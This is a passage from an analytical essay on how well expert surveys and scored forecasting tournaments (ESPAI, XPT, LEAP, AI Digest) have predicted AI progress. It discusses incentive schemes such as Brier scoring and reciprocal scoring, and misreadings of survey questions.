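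The first is that they show what researchers think. The surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about it causing a catastrophe. People have often assumed that none do, which would reassure the public if it were true. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction. Three questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power had medians of 5%, 5% and 10%.

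This claim holds even if every number is a bad forecast, provided that the respondents were sincere and typical of their field. Grace has good evidence that they were fairly typical. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit in protest. Worried researchers may have been more eager to take part, but the median was also 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

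That last result is less reassuring about the number itself, because if people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may be a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but worth worrying about". Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". She replies that someone who meant one in a million would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that many respondents gave much higher figures, which can hardly all be failed attempts to express tiny probabilities. In 2023, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10%. Her reply is a good defence of the claim that many researchers are seriously concerned, but a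 weaker one of 5% as a measurement, because nobody has tried the "1 in X" format on the researchers.

Comparisons between years are also fairly reliable as a record of changing opinion. AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical, so new phrasing is unlikely to explain the 13-year shift in the HLMI date. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the other respondents.

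Grace's other reason is that policy relies on guesses anyway. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology has to guess how large the benefits and harms will be. She argues that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of the decision-makers.

She is right that policymakers who refuse to forecast are still guessing. They need some estimate, but ESPAI is not the only source of one. Grace and colleagues themselves recommend combining it with trends in computing, economic models and the views of professional forecasters. How much the survey adds depends on how accurate it is, so its poor record matters here. An official deciding which jobs to protect first would have learned very little from the order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to master the survey's tasks. The argument also does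 not support planning around 2047, a date that would have been decades later if the question had been about occupations instead of tasks.

### What accuracy payments could have fixed

Suppose AI Impacts had turned its $50 into an accuracy payment based on the Brier score. If a respondent's answer about a distant milestone were 20 percentage points away from her honest belief, this would reduce her expected payment by only $2, and she would not learn the result for decades. Such a small and delayed incentive would be unlikely to persuade a busy researcher to spend an afternoon on the question.

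The incentive is stronger for milestones that AI has already reached. If the 2022 panel had faced the same rule, anyone who gave a 50% chance to AI writing simple Python programs by 2025 would have forfeited $50 × 0.5², or $12.50, and the organisers could have settled immediately. That sum would have justified a few minutes of searching for anyone who suspected that AI could already do the task. Payment also made the public much more careful about inflation, which they could have looked up too. Of ESPAI's faults, an accuracy payment would most plausibly have reduced the mistakes about the recent past.

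A cheaper fix for the falling probabilities would be software that warns respondents when they give a later year a lower probability than an earlier one. The gap between HLMI and FAOL also calls for a different questionnaire. AI Impacts gave most questions to random subsets of people, so a typical respondent probably had no chance to notice that the two dates conflicted. Even if she had been paid for accuracy, she would have answered the one question in front of her as she understood it. The organisers could ask some people both questions, show them the two dates and invite them to explain or revise their answers. They could do the same with the two answer formats. Some of the gap might remain, but readers would then know whether respondents really thought of tasks and occupations as different things.

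Accuracy payments would also require clearer questions than those in ESPAI. The survey counts a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab tries. Outsiders can't easily tell what a lab could have done. Even for tasks that labs had attempted, Alexander relied on a panel of judges and described the grading as hard and subjective. Respondents with money at stake would have good reason to dispute the grades.

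Haste may explain why respondents misread some questions, since the survey took so little time. It is a less convincing explanation for their failure to foresee ChatGPT, because they had nothing to look up and thinking longer might only have produced a more elaborate wrong answer. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. AI Impacts has also had few ESPAI respondents whose track records it could follow, since only 45 of the roughly 740 in 2022 had taken part in 2016. To follow more, it would have to invite the same people back each time.

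## Have scored forecasts of AI done better?

If expert surveys went wrong mainly because they lacked incentives, AI's progress should have surprised forecasters much less when they stood to gain from accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is a good test of this. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organisers had advertised payments of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how participants discussed the questions in teams, revised their forecasts and could win prizes for well-argued explanations.

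By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a poor record on AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Language models also scored higher than the forecasters expected on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. On average, superforecasters gave these four results a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Unbiased forecasts would have averaged roughly 50%, because results should exceed a sensible middle estimate about half the time.

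The closest unscored comparison is the ESPAI panel of the same year, which also underestimated AI's progress. The two groups' questions were too different to show which group forecast better, but the XPT's participants made the same mistake even though they were rewarded for accuracy.

Superforecasters and experts faced the same incentives in the XPT, so incentives probably don't explain why the experts did better on AI. Their knowledge of the subject might, but the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in green technology, and there it made them less accurate. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect rapid progress in whatever field they work in, and AI happened to progress rapidly. Over all 38 questions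 the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended existing trends.

### The same question without a reward

After the tournament, the organisers sent participants a follow-up survey that offered no reward for accuracy. It repeated a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Hadshar gives the median answers:

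| Group | Tournament, with incentives | Follow-up survey, without |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

At face value, the reward made no difference to the superforecasters' forecasts and raised the experts'. But most of the people in the right-hand column, including at least 48 of the 58 experts, had not answered the question in the tournament. The tournament figure comes from only ten experts, so the median could have moved a lot if one or two had changed their forecasts. Survey respondents also worked alone, without the team discussions, and answered between November 2022 and February 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. Any of these differences could have shifted the answers as much as the missing reward did.

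The survey does contain one sign of carelessness. Respondents also estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same 15% growth in a year. Superforecasters said 3.8% and experts 16%, higher than the 3% and 10% they gave for such growth by 2100, although an event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. Mentioning AI may have caused a framing effect. The tournament did not include both questions, so it can't show whether a reward would have made people notice the contradiction.

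### Paying for forecasts of catastrophe

Ordinary accuracy payments can't reward honest answers to the XPT's longest-range questions about human extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, and the organisers promise to pay her $10 × (1 − Brier score) when the century ends. She can collect only if humanity survives, in which case reporting a probability of r earns her $10 × (1 − r²). She therefore does best by reporting 0%, whatever she believes. Prediction markets have the same defect, since nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet on extinction.

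The XPT used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. In the basic version, the organisers recruit people with strong track records and split them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and earns more the closer she comes. Suppose she starts with $100 and loses $1 for every squared percentage point of error. If she says 8% and the other team's median is 5%, she is three points out, so she loses $9 and receives $91. The organisers can pay her as soon as both teams have answered. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, see this speed as a major advantage, because forecasters can find out in days how they did on a question about the next 25 years.

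The scheme works if a forecaster's best guess about the other team is also her best guess about the world. If her research points to 8% and she expects equally careful people to reach the same figure, she should say 8%. But if she thinks the others will be complacent and settle on 2%, an honest answer of 8% would cost her $36, and she would earn more by saying 2% too.

She might also be tempted to do no research. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all name the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever they settle on, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

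That argument assumes that people who do the work expect one another to reach the same answer, which is doubtful for AI. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts barely moved towards each other during four months of discussion. At the end, the median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that the other team won't have seen. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chances would not be independent if the article were in a language that nobody on the team could read.

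They also tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 online workers to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a little over three weeks ahead. They randomly divided the workers into three groups. One competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed for the same prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters most closely, and the third knew that a random draw would decide the winners. Both scored groups were more accurate than the unscored one, by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, and were almost equally accurate. On a stricter measure that also graded how well people judged their own uncertainty, ordinary scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

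The experiment is good evidence that scoring improves forecasts, at least among online workers, but the forecaster's skill seems to matter more. Seventeen superforecasters beat the workers who, like them, could win prizes for accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. Effort may explain part of that lead, since the typical superforecaster spent more than two hours on the survey and the typical worker about 40 minutes.

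Nobody can run the same check on forecasts for 2100, which strengthens the objection that reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting opinion. For example, if the XPT had used reciprocal scoring for the Olympiad question, a superforecaster who privately thought the chance was 30%, but expected her colleagues to say about 2%, would have earned the most by saying about 2% herself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that predicting opinions feels less solid than predicting outcomes. They would trust the method only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict things that can be measured.

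The rule also makes agreement hard to interpret. During the XPT, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because they learned from one another's arguments or because they learned what the others were going to say.

### Twenty-three per cent of what?

The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, regardless of their answers. It also awards prizes for accuracy, measured by proper scoring rules, and for good explanations. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier AI surveys, including ESPAI, for relying on payments unrelated to accuracy.

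To score a forecast, the organisers need an outcome that they can establish. LEAP gave its panel descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but nobody will be able to look up which of the three came true. LEAP therefore asked what percentage of its own panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. In their report of 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the 23% was a predicted share of panelists.

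It is a mistake to read a forecast share of votes as a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, by Yarrow Bouchard, who spotted this mistake, compares it to reading a forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he would win the election. The share can be higher or lower than the probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she expects on average is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, and since LEAP scores this kind of answer by squared error, 26% is her best answer. A reader who treated it as her probability would overstate that probability by six percentage points.

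Few people do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. The blogger titotal suspects that many panelists simply gave the probability of rapid progress, and reports that one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. Titotal persuaded the institute to change the report's text, which by 2 December said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The new wording describes the question correctly, but it doesn't show how panelists understood the question when they answered.

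Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's leaders, replied that asking about the panel allows researchers to reward accuracy and separates an eccentric's own views from what he expects his peers to say. He also pointed out that the error did not affect the report's main findings. Both points are fair, but rewarding accuracy this way made the question harder. titotal suggests asking people for their own probability, unscored, and adding a separate question about the panel that LEAP can score. The unscored answer would be more useful to anyone who wants to know what experts believe.

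### LEAP and the AI Digest survey against events

On its more conventional questions, LEAP's early record resembles the XPT's. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the previous leading models one each. The score predicted for 2030 was therefore reached several years early, but a difference of four problems is weak evidence of how well the panel forecasts.

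In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

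The 2025 AI Digest survey did better on benchmarks. Its forecasters competed for places on a public leaderboard, though they could stay anonymous, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts of the 421 participants with the actual results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median was also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research. It was too low on computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%), and too high on fixing software bugs (88% against 80.9%).

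They did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

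The leaderboard may have done little to make the benchmark forecasts good. AI Digest found its participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. They believed in rapid progress before anyone offered to score them. About two-thirds of those on the leaderboard also answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which made a score of 40% easier to imagine. But within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so a belief in rapid progress does not by itself explain the good forecasts.

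### Incentives, skill and knowledge

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some misses were very large. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

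This ranking fits poorly with the view that incentives matter most. Superforecasters have spent years in contests that reward accuracy, while company leaders have commercial reasons to exaggerate. The leaders also know about models their companies haven't released, which may help their forecasts more than any scoring rule would. But Todd's ranking also roughly matches how much progress each group expected, and progress was exceptionally fast during this period. If AI had stalled, the same forecasting habits might have put the superforecasters first, as their lower expectations did on hydrogen.

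The same problem affects the other comparisons. One run of rapid progress decided most of the AI questions, so a group that was right about the general pace would have looked good on nearly all of them. None of these projects randomly offered accuracy rewards to some AI experts and superforecasters but not to others. A trial that did so would show how rewards affect each group's accuracy, and comparing the two groups under the same rules would show how much their backgrounds matter. Even then, separating forecasting skill from knowledge of AI would require people who have both.

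Superforecasters may also be better at revising forecasts than at making them years ahead. The XPT's forecasts stopped in October 2022, so its participants could not revise them in response to ChatGPT. LEAP, by contrast, asked its panelists in 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. By then the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.
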